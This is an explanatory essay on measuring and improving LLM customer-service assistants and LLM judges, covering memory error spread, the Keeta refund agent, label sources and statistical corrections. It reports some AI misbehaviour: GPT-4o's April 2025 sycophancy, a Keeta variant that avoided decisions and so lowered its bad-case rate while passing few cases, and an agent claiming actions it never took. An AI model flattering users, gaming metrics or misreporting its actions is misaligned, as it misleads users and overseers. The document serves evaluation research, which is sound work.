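Stored memory can spread an error without retraining. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied agents that imitate records of similar past tasks. The researchers compared a driving agent's ordinary memory with a version in which they replaced the agent's actions with the correct ones. The agent with ordinary memory immediately did worse. When they added errors to the agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. This happened even when the agent stored nothing new, so the initial errors alone were enough to cause the drop.

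Deleting a bad record may not remove the error, because the system can learn it again from other records the error produced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers from its past replies that customers have 30 days to return shoes, saves this as a rule and follows it in a dozen conversations. Staff delete the rule, but the conversations stay in memory. The next time the assistant looks for patterns in its records, it infers the same rule from those conversations and saves it again.

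To limit this, Wang and colleagues tested agents that write fresh guidance for each task from raw records and then discard it. Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four comparisons:

| Model and task | Success when discarding guidance | Success when storing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
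| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

A basic agent without stored guidance succeeded on 29.3% of household tasks, and Llama with stored guidance did slightly worse. Storing guidance was harmful in these tests, but the results don't prove that reproduced errors were the cause. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which is weaker evidence.

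If the assistant also stores the replies that reuse an error, counting only the direct reuses understates the damage. If each stored error causes an average of R new ones, the total is 1 + R + R² + … errors. This total is 2 when R is 0.5, but when R is 1 or more, it keeps growing until errors affect nearly every question on that topic.

### What the remedies cost

Hiding the automated judge's flags until reviewers have given their verdicts takes almost no extra work. But the reply itself can also influence reviewers, and they have to read it to judge it. They could read the question, look up the policy and write down the answer before opening the reply. If this adds a minute per reply, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours instead of 33.

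It takes less work to do this for a random 200 replies and review the other 800 in the usual way. If reviewers found errors in 8% of the first group and 4% of the second, that would suggest that ordinary review misses about half of the errors, although with groups this size, the gap is only just too large to attribute to chance.

The company can still show reviewers the machine's verdict afterwards, as Dong and colleagues did, and keep both the original and revised human verdicts. This takes a second pass, but it gives reviewers a chance to learn about mistakes like the one in the meiosis video.

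Planting errors is a way to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose the company writes 50 false replies and mixes them in with the real ones, and reviewers catch 25 of them. They also find 40 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the real total is 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%, which puts the total between about 60 and 110. The company also still doesn't know which of the approved replies are wrong.

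Writing good planted errors takes effort. Dong and colleagues had to exclude 8 of their original 34. The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Beck's participants caught 82% of digit errors but only 31% of errors that involved the rules, so a company that planted only typos would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. The company must also remove the planted false replies before anyone uses the set.

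The company should record whether each label came from a reviewer who judged the reply before seeing any machine verdict, from a reviewer who approved a machine verdict, or from a model alone. It can then score each group separately. If it assigned replies to the groups at random and the assistant scores 92% on independently judged replies but 96% on those with approved verdicts, the approval process has probably inflated the score.

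For systems with memory, Wang and colleagues attach to each stored run a list of the saved rules that the agent had retrieved, and keep the list even after deleting the rules. If the company did this, it could find and recheck every reply that the assistant wrote with the "30 days" rule in view. Some of those replies will be fine, because the list shows only that the assistant had the rule available. The company has to keep these lists from the first reply, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later.

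## What can stand in for the first human review

The company could avoid these errors without reading all 1,000 replies if it had another source of evidence outside the assistant. It might use an earlier system's logs, labels from a stronger model, examples with known answers, automated checks, or customers' ratings.

These substitutes work much better as training material than as a standard for checking a system's output, so the system can improve a great deal while its operators still don't know how often it is wrong.

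### Logs from an earlier system

New systems often replace old ones. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to handle complaints about missing items, late deliveries and refunds, but wanted a smaller model that it could run itself. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe training the replacement on GPT-5.4's past conversations and then updating it five times.

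GPT-5.4 had made mistakes, so the team screened its conversations first. Programs removed conversations that mixed languages or contained invalid sequences of actions. A screening model then read every remaining conversation alongside the log of the agent's actions. It looked for specific faults, such as a claim to have contacted the courier when the log contained no such action. A low customer rating didn't count as proof of a fault. The model sorted the conversations into "no problem", "problem" and "inconclusive", and the team trained only on those marked "no problem".

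The team also divided the training set among regions and types of complaint as evenly as the logs allowed. In an early snapshot, one type of complaint made up 37.8% of the conversations, and copying that proportion would have left few examples of rarer complaints.

The training run used about 15,000 conversations. Even at two minutes each, people would have needed 500 hours to read them. The new model completed 93.0% of the cases in a simulated test, compared with 79.0% for the open model it started from. This result is the best argument for using old logs, because the team got a competent model without a large labelling project.

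However, the new model also made more confirmed mistakes. An automated inspection found a "bad case" in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% for the original open model and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues explain that a model learns the procedures by imitating old conversations, but doesn't learn to avoid errors that appear only when it acts on its own. Nobody could tell from GPT-5.4's logs which mistakes a different model would make.

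Screening logs before retraining on them seems to matter a lot. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) simulated a maths model that developers kept retraining on its own logs. Some of the logged problems had false premises or altered numbers, and some of the corrections were wrong. When 15% of a batch was harmful in this way, retraining on everything cut accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6%. A system that filtered the logs improved from 75.9% to 77.6%, but it could also retry and return to an earlier version, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

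The company in the example has no earlier assistant, but it probably has old emails from its customer service staff, which would be useful if handled with some care. Keeta's team at first inserted messages from human staff into the agent's conversations, which risked teaching the model to mention steps it had never taken and facts that only staff could know. In the end, the team used staff messages only as a guide to tone.

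### An outside model as inspector

After the cold start, Keeta's model served part of the live traffic, and the team used its failures for the next update. They had an outside frontier model find those failures, because a model that diagnosed its own failures would tend to reinforce its errors.

First, the inspector model scores each conversation for signs of a fault. Full analysis takes a lot of resources, so only some conversations go further, including the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones that might reveal new kinds of failure. The inspector writes up each case and cites a specific point in the record for every conclusion. A separate reviewer model then challenges the write-up. The system confirms a failure only if the reviewer agrees and the evidence is complete.

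At each stage, the inspector receives the conversation, the agent's actions, the state of the order and the relevant policy. It isn't given the name of the model that wrote the replies or their scores from earlier checks, so it can't mark a conversation down merely because a weak version produced it, unless it recognises the model's style, which is harder to hide.

Two refund conversations from Saudi Arabia show why the policy matters. In one, a customer had paid for desserts, but the order was never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from a different shop and kept showing it after the customer objected. The inspector confirmed a failure. In the other, the agent also showed an order from the wrong shop and never told the frustrated customer where the refund was. The inspector found no fault because the policy required the agent to ask the customer to choose an order first, and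 the order it showed was only a suggestion.

People still do several jobs, but none of them requires reading a whole round of conversations. Business staff write and revise the policies, and engineers repair the tools or instructions when the inspector traces a failure to them. Cases that the inspector can't settle may go to manual review, and a person must approve each release.

The bad-case rates below come from a fixed test of 559 simulated conversations. The satisfaction figures come from live customers, whom Keeta split between its own model and GPT-5.4 over the same period.

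| Version | Confirmed bad cases | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| After cold start | 6.42% | 4.6 points lower |
| First update | 4.35% | 8.0 points lower |
| Second update | 4.72% | 4.9 points lower |
| Third update | 4.47% | 3.1 points lower |
| Fourth update | 4.11% | 0.3 points higher |
| Fifth update | 1.97% | 1.7 points higher |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | |

The final rate of 1.97% is 11 conversations, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4. The team chose the fifth update from four training variants scored on the same 559 cases, so luck may have lowered the rate. But all four variants had between 10 and 16 bad cases, compared with about 23 for the fourth update, so luck in the selection explains little of the drop.

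### Why the rate is a lower bound

Jiang and colleagues calculate the bad-case rate by dividing the confirmed failures by all the conversations in the set, including those that never got a full analysis or ended as inconclusive. They therefore describe the rate from live traffic as a conservative lower bound. The company would likewise report 6% instead of 8% if it counted only the errors among the replies its judge flagged.

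The bound holds only if the confirmed failures are real. If reviewers also confirmed 25 of the judge's 30 false alarms, the company would report 8.5%, which is above the true rate. Ruling this out would require comparing the inspector's verdicts with people's, and Jiang and colleagues write that this calibration "remains to be reported". Until it is, nobody outside the team can tell what the inspector's sensitivity and specificity are, just as the company doesn't know those of its own judge at launch.

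The rate could also exaggerate the improvement, because the team trains the model on the failures that the inspector confirms. Suppose the company does the same, and training eliminates 40 of the 60 errors its judge can catch but none of the 20 it misses. The measured rate would fall by two-thirds, from 6% to 2%, while the true rate would fall by only half, from 8% to 4%. Keeta's measured rate fell by 69%, but the inspector's figures alone can't show whether true failures fell as much.

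Customer satisfaction provides some independent evidence that the model improved, but it is imprecise. The 1.7-point lead after the fifth update has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so Keeta's model could plausibly be 3 points worse than GPT-5.4 or 6 points better. After the first update, confirmed bad cases fell by a third, but the satisfaction gap widened. This may be chance, because there were so few ratings in the early periods, but it is still a good reason not to treat the inspector's rate as a measure of what customers experience.

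### Labels from a stronger model

A company with no earlier system can use a stronger model to label its data. Those labels can be useful for training, but they are a poor reference for checking the system's answers.

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that sorts documents into categories. A small classifier labels the documents it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model judge, whose labels then become training data for the classifier.

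The researchers tested the idea on news articles in four categories. They trained the first classifier on only 1,200 labelled articles to keep it weak, and it classified 66.1% of 1,000 test articles correctly. They then ran it on another 800 articles, and the judge labelled the 328 for which its predictions were uncertain. After they retrained it on the original articles plus those the judge had labelled, the classifier got 71.8% of the test articles right without the judge's help. The figure was the same with each of two judges from different companies.

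The judges were right on 83–84% of the test articles that the classifier was unsure about, so more than 50 of the 328 new labels were probably wrong. But the classifier was right on only about 42% of such articles. Labels with many errors can still be useful for training if they are much better than the system's own.

SIFT also has a release gate, a test that an updated classifier must pass before it replaces the current one. To see whether the gate would reject a bad update, the researchers mislabelled 60% of the business articles in the training data. The classifier's F1 score on business news fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the gate blocked it. This was an easy case because the drop was so large, and the gate could detect it because the test articles had correct labels. If the same faulty process had labelled the test set, the corrupted classifier might have passed.

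The experiment began with 1,200 labelled articles, and the labels on its 1,000 test articles came from the benchmark, not the judge, so it doesn't show that a company can start with no labels. Răduță and colleagues describe a way to start from unlabelled pages, in which the judge labels a few hundred and the classifier trains on those, but they illustrate it with invented figures. Even in that illustration, staff have to write category definitions, typical phrases and a small set of examples with known labels.

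Those staff do less work than in a full labelling project, but their choices matter more. If their examples leave out a new type of document, the gate can't detect when the classifier handles it badly. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge that a blind spot shared by the judge and the test set would persist.

The judge's labels also don't make up for a large set of correct ones. In a later experiment, the same kind of classifier, trained on the benchmark's full training set, was right on 91.0% of the test articles by itself. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of each label because that set was far larger, but it shows how much room for improvement remained at 71.8%.

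### Examples with known answers

Some examples don't need a judge because the answer is known when they are created. For example, a program could turn each line of the company's returns policy into a question and answer. If the policy allows 14 days for shoes, the program would pair "How long do I have to return shoes?" with "14 days". It can write hundreds of such pairs in seconds.

To reduce annotation, Schelb and colleagues created 25,000 artificial examples for their study of Latin literature. They wanted a model to explain how a later author had reworked an earlier text, by linking each word to its source and labelling it as copied, given a different ending or replaced. For each example, a program changed some of the words in a Latin passage and inserted the result into an unrelated passage. Because the program had made the changes, it could record the correct labels.

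The model learned from artificial examples what Schelb and colleagues call the shape of the task, including that most words in the later text have no source, but it couldn't learn the conventions of human annotators from them. In Latin, for example, a writer can attach "-que", meaning "and", to the end of a word. Annotators treat the word as a copy with or without this ending, but the artificial examples never showed this. Many of the words the model wrongly labelled as changed were of this kind, until the researchers added a rule to handle them.

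The artificial examples also made the human corrections more useful, and the method worked because it combined the two. After training on the artificial examples, the model needed only 200 corrected passages, and it improved more when people corrected passages where its predictions were least certain than when they corrected random ones. Without the artificial examples, correcting random passages worked better.

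The study is weaker as evidence about the quality of the standard. A single annotator made the corrections, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement between annotators. The annotator also started from the model's suggestions, which may have biased the answers towards them. The researchers knew that 200 corrections were enough only because they had a full set of annotations to test against. A company that stopped after 200 would have to assume that its task was similar.

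The company's conventions would cause the same problem. A program generating questions from the policy would have no information about the reviewers' decision to fail replies that leave out an important condition. It would also lack data on how often customers ask about each topic and on which of their phrasings the assistant misinterprets.

### Starting from a task description

Atreja and colleagues automate more of the cold start. Pioneer Agent's cold-start mode turns a plain-language description of a task into a trained model. An AI agent searches for data, sets aside examples for testing, builds a training set and trains several versions of the model, using the results of each to decide what to change.

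The gains were often large. One small model's score on a multiple-choice science test rose from 5.3% to 72.6%. Much of that came from learning the format, since the original model often wrote new questions instead of choosing an answer. Another model's F1 score on spam detection rose from 0.159 to 0.997.

The agent still starts from human labels when it can find them. It downloads existing labelled data where possible, and asks a stronger model to invent examples only for custom tasks that have no public data. The eight cold-start tests were all well-known benchmarks, so other people had already supplied the questions and answers. The results are good evidence that an agent can find and use such data, but little evidence of what happens when a company's task is new and the agent has to make up its own test.

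The agent also chose between versions using the same held-out examples that produced the reported scores. This selection can't explain a gain of 67 points, but it might explain some of the smaller ones. For example, a stronger model's score on the science test rose 1.6 points after 13 rounds, from 91.7% to 93.3%.

### Checks that a program can run

Programming is one of the few tasks where an automated check can judge a model's answers without human review. In one Pioneer Agent experiment, a model learned from 374 programming problems and then attempted 164 others, and automated tests checked whether its code worked. The share it solved rose from 71.3% to 92.7%. People had to write the problems and tests, but nobody had to read the model's answers, and the same tests can score any later model.

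Keeta's simulated test applies this idea to conversation. A program tracks orders, refunds and cancellations while a language model plays the customer. A refund exists only if the agent has carried out the refund action, so the agent gets no credit for just telling the customer that the money is on its way. To pass a case, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the order in the right state. The model playing the customer is given only the information a real customer would have seen, so it can't reveal the answer to the agent.

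This leaves the judge less to decide, because records show whether a refund went through. It also revealed a failure that the inspector's bad-case rate would not have shown. One experimental version of Keeta's model learned to hand conversations to human staff straight away. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly better than the 1.97% of the version that Keeta deployed, because it made hardly any decisions that could be wrong. But it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

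The test depends on the simulation being realistic, but Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones. Software generates the cases from the current policy, so a misreading of the policy could produce a wrong test, and a gap in the policy could produce no test. The program also ignores tone and clarity. GPT-5.4 passed 96.8% of the simulated cases, yet the inspector confirmed a bad case in 4.60% of the same conversations.

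Replies to most of the company's policy questions are harder to check than replies about an order's status. A program can easily check that a reply contains "14 days", but it can't as easily tell whether the reply applies those 14 days to the right item or leaves out an exception.

### What customers' reactions add

Customers know what they meant to ask, and they may find out later whether the answer was useful. No model has this information. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether it helps by having models revise replies with and without the user's feedback, including in some artificial cases where the correct fix was known. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem much more often, but automated judges often failed to notice and preferred the worse reply.

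Earlier results were less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback from conversations improved scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback has seemed ineffective partly because of how researchers evaluate it. Their experiment supports this, but it is easier to show that feedback can fix a particular reply than that it improves a model in general.

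A written complaint such as "I asked about shoes, not shirts" contains much more information than a thumbs-down. Suppose a company's assistant sends 1,000 replies, 80 of which are wrong, and customers rate 100 of the replies, including 8 of the wrong ones. Customers notice 4 of those errors and give them a thumbs-down, but they also give a thumbs-down to 9 correct replies because they don't like the company's policy. Only 4 of the 13 thumbs-downs point to a wrong reply, and the company has found just 4 of its 80 errors.

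A customer who is wrongly told they have 30 days to return their shoes will probably be happier than one who is correctly told they have 14. If the company trains the assistant on customer ratings, it may teach the assistant to promise more than the policy allows.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems in a chat product with real users. The developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, then found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a good answer, so the predictors scored long replies higher. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant was saying something pleasant. The developers kept the predictors only as an extra score for ranking possible replies.

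Keeta's team rejected customer satisfaction as a training reward because most customers never leave a rating, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier or bad food. These problems matter less when a company compares two systems, because late couriers affect customers of both systems. Ratings can therefore help show which system customers prefer, even when they can't show whether a particular reply was right.

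Customers' actions may reveal more than their ratings do. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes, as future work, having a model predict what a user will do next and learn from what follows, such as a purchase, a cancellation or a repeated request. If a customer politely gives up, their behaviour still shows that they didn't buy anything. A return can also expose a mistake that the customer couldn't see at the time, though only after a delay. The paper notes that behaviour is a biased signal too, since a customer may return shoes that don't fit even if the assistant was accurate.

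### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also assessed that user ratings had probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable replies. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so it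 doesn't support blaming them for the whole failure.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had added to the training. It was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because, if users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial.

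A few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the good test results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements looked good.

The expert testers' impressions don't prove that human review would have prevented the release, because they were vague and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. A reviewer with a written rule against excessive agreement would have had a better chance of identifying the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery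 that users eventually tire of, but it won't reveal mistakes they never discover.

### What people still have to judge

Of the five substitutes, only automated checks fully replace human verdicts on individual outputs, and only where a record shows whether the output is correct. If 300 of the assistant's 1,000 replies only report an order's status, a program can compare all of them with the order database. Reviewers then have 700 replies to read, which takes about 23 hours instead of 33. Someone has to write the check and make sure the database is correct, but the company can reuse the check in every later round.

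Synthetic examples can replace much of the labelling that teaches a system how a task works. They can also serve as test questions when the policy gives a clear answer. In less clear cases, people still have to decide which replies are acceptable, usually by reading real examples.

Old logs and model labels mostly move human judgment to other tasks. At Keeta, people write the policies, repair the tools and approve releases, and in SIFT they define the categories and choose the test examples. This can save a lot of time, since writing a policy is much faster than reading 15,000 conversations. But people still need to check some of the outputs that Keeta's screening model and SIFT's judge pass, because neither can measure its own error rate.

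Customers rate replies without the returns policy in front of them, so their ratings are a poor way to decide whether a reply was correct. The ratings are still worth collecting to compare versions and to find complaints that staff should read.

The 20 errors that the company's judge missed would be hard to catch with any combination of these methods. If five of them concern the status of an order, a program can find those. A stronger model might catch some of the other 15, but the company can't tell how many remain until someone reads replies that both models passed.

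## Checking an automated judge against the reference set

Once people have read the replies that the automated judge passed, the company can measure the judge's accuracy. The judge caught 60 of the 80 wrong replies and wrongly flagged 30 of the 920 right ones. The company wants to use these figures to interpret the judge's flags in later weeks, when people won't read every reply.

The figures are only useful for this if they came from a fair test and the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rates. A careful company can ensure that the test is fair, but not that the rates stay the same. Assuming that they do causes some of the worst errors described below.

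### Tuning and testing

The first round was a fair test of the original judge because the company wrote the judge's instructions before any human verdicts existed. If staff now study the 20 missed errors and rewrite the instructions, the new version might catch 75 of the 80, but that would not be a fair test because staff had already seen the errors. They should revise the instructions using only the tuning part of the reference set, settle on one version, and run it once on the frozen set.

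The best tuning score can't replace that final test, because it is partly luck. In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) tried 20 settings for a program that labels the emotion in a conversation. On one dataset, the best setting's tuning score suggested a gain of 3.4 points in F1, but the gain on the test data was 0.35 points. On another dataset the tuning score was about right, but the researchers could tell which score was accurate only by running the test.

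The company should report sensitivity and specificity separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide an improvement. Suppose the frozen set holds 40 wrong replies and 460 right ones:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies flagged | 30 of 40 (75%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Right replies left unflagged | 445 of 460 (96.7%) | 437 of 460 (95%) |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.2% |

The new judge is less accurate overall but misses fewer errors. In a round like the first, it would miss 12 errors instead of 20 and raise 46 false alarms instead of 30. That's worthwhile if a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time and a missed error costs a customer a refund. But the test had only 40 errors, so a difference of four could be luck.

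### Comparing the judge with people

The judge's kappa with the settled human verdicts is 0.68, while the company's two reviewers had a kappa of only 0.32 with each other. The settled verdicts are more reliable than either reviewer's, so a high kappa is easier to reach with them than with a single reviewer. The gap therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than a person. A fairer comparison scores each reviewer against the settled verdicts too. If each was right in half of their disputes, each reviewer's kappa is 0.66, about the same as the judge's.

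Even a judge that matches people this well may be wrong, because people can agree on a mistake. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) studied whether entries in two databases describe the same thing. They separately scored 102 pairs of entries and reached a kappa of 0.90, but their average scores failed to reject 9 of the 52 pairs known not to match. Three language models had kappas of 0.74 to 0.87 with this human consensus, and a model could have raised its kappa by copying the nine mistakes.

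People's error rates also depend on the cases they're given. *From Alarms to Probabilities* describes people reviewing possible machine faults in factories. On a blind test of hard cases, the reviewers' false-positive rate was 57.9%. For clear cases, the researchers assumed a rate of 5–10%. A frozen set full of borderline replies would therefore be a poor standard unless reviewers had a way to settle them, such as a written policy.

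Two judges with the same kappa can also make very different mistakes. A tired reviewer misses different errors on different days, so a second reader will find many of them. A language model that misapplies the gift-card rule will usually misapply it every time. No agreement statistic can show what a judge's mistakes have in common, so the company should read the judge's 20 misses and look for a pattern.

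### Correcting the flagged rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the company can work backwards from the share of replies it flags to the share that are wrong. Let e be the true error rate, f the flagged rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The flagged replies consist of the wrong replies that the judge catches and the right ones it flags by mistake:

f = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)

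Collecting the terms that contain e gives:

f = e × (s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

e = (f + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first round, the judge flagged 9% of replies, and the formula returns the true 8%. Suppose that in a later week it flags 15%:

e = (0.15 + 0.967 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.967 − 1) ≈ 16.4%

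The correction lowers the estimate in the first round and raises it in the later week. When errors are rare, false alarms outnumber misses, so the flagged rate is too high. The reverse happens when errors are common. For this judge, false alarms and misses balance at an error rate of about 11.5%.

The judge flags about 3.3% of correct replies, so it would flag about that share of even a perfect assistant's replies. If it flagged only 2% in some week, the formula would give a negative error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. In that study, a model decided whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

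### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The 16.4% figure is less precise than it looks because the company estimated the judge's sensitivity from only 80 errors. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 65% to 84%. At 65% the formula gives an error rate of 19.0%, and at 84% it gives 14.5%.

The specificity and the flagged rate are uncertain too. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula that combines all three. If n is the number of replies in the later week, and the company measured the judge on w wrong replies and r right ones, then:

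variance of e = [f(1 − f)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/w + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/r] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

For a week of 1,000 replies, this gives 16.4%, plus or minus 4 points. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. Even with 100,000 replies, the margin would be about 2.6 points, and the company would need more human verdicts to reduce it further. A larger share of those verdicts should be on wrong replies, because for an error rate like this one the margin is smallest with about one wrong reply for every two right ones. The first round had one wrong reply for every 11 or 12 right ones.

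Specificity matters more when the thing being counted is rare. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from validating the test on only 32 uninfected people.

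Reporting these intervals is still much more honest than reporting the judge's raw score, as is usually done. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that caught 70% of incorrect answers and passed 90% of correct ones. Intervals calculated from the raw score hardly ever contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real comparisons between chatbots, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is more than many published differences between models.

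### Adding fresh human verdicts

The company could also have people read a few replies each week and use them to correct the judge's figure for that week. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Count a "wrong" verdict as 1 and a "right" verdict as 0. Then:

estimate = judge's average on the unread replies − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the reviewed replies

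The second average measures how far the judge is off, and subtracting it removes the judge's bias. The method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose reviewers read a random 200 replies from a later week and find 36 wrong. The judge caught 27 of those and raised 5 false alarms, so it flagged 32. It also flagged 1,500 of the 10,000 replies that nobody read:

estimate = 15% − (16% − 18%) = 17%

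The human verdicts alone give an estimate of 18%. The combined estimate is lower because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the reviewed sample than of the full week, which suggests that the sample happened to have a higher error rate than the week did. The combined estimate has a margin of error of 3.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the human verdicts alone. Without the judge, people would have had to read about 410 replies to get the same margin.

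A judge doesn't always help in this way. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) gives the condition. There must be many more machine verdicts than human ones, and the variance of the difference between them must be smaller than the variance of the human verdicts:

Var(human − judge) < Var(human)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, this means roughly that the judge must disagree with people less often than e × (1 − e), where e is the assistant's error rate. In the first round it disagreed on 5% of replies, which is below 8% × 92%, or 7.4%, so using it improves the estimate. If the assistant had made only 20 errors, and the judge had missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, it would disagree with people on 3.7% of replies, while 2% × 98% is just under 2%. Using the judge would then make the estimate worse despite its accuracy of over 96%,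 because its false alarms would outnumber the real errors. The company would have to read almost twice as many replies to make up for it.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much the judge counts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes out the adjusted formula, which can be rearranged as:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unread replies − judge's average on reviewed replies)

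Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With the best choice of λ, a large enough sample gives an interval at least as narrow as human verdicts alone would. In the case with only 20 errors, the best λ is about 0.3, and using the judge then cuts the company's reading by about a fifth instead of doubling it.

### Which correction to use

The two corrections make different assumptions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, provided that the human verdicts are a random sample of the same outputs. To estimate an error rate of 8% to within 2 points with the company's judge, people would have to read about 480 replies using prediction-powered inference or about 820 using Rogan–Gladen, compared with about 710 without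 the judge.

If people are going to read a fresh sample anyway, the Rogan–Gladen correction can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same when they compared seven language-model judges on human votes between pairs of chatbots. For the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

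Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the verdicts are old. In the first round, the judge flagged 9% of replies and 8% were wrong, so its figure was one point too high. Subtracting that point from the later week's figure would give 14% instead of 16.4%. The adjustment is out of date because the balance of misses and false alarms changes with the error rate. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased when the error rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't.

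### When the judge's error rates change

Sensitivity is an average over kinds of error, so it can change with the mix of errors even if the judge stays the same. In the first round, 2% of questions were about gift cards, the assistant got a quarter of them wrong, and the judge missed every one of those errors. Suppose gift-card questions rise to 10% in December, and nothing else changes. The true error rate rises from 8% to 9.4%, but the judge flags only 8.5% of replies. The Rogan–Gladen correction turns that into an estimate of 7.3%, so the company would wrongly report an improvement.

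The company could calculate separate rates for each topic, as *From Alarms to Probabilities* does for groups of recordings that differ in difficulty. But the correction can't help with gift cards. The judge flags none of those errors, so its flags can't be used to estimate how many there are, and people have to read those replies.

Updating the assistant can have the same effect. In the earlier example, retraining halved the true error rate to 4% but removed only errors that the judge could catch. The judge's sensitivity fell from 75% to 50%, because half of the remaining errors were of the kind it misses. If the company still uses 75% to correct its estimate, it will get an error rate of 2.6% instead of 4%.

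Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure of this kind. The study compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows what each method reported as Gemma 3's lead, in points:

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
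| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same judge error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the raw result less accurate, and its 95% intervals excluded the true value. Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's, so a single pair of error rates couldn't be right for both models. The correction also divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mistake in those rates. That figure is 0.72 for the company's judge, but it was 0.09 for Mistral Large assessing Gemma's answers, barely better than chance. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead almost threefold.

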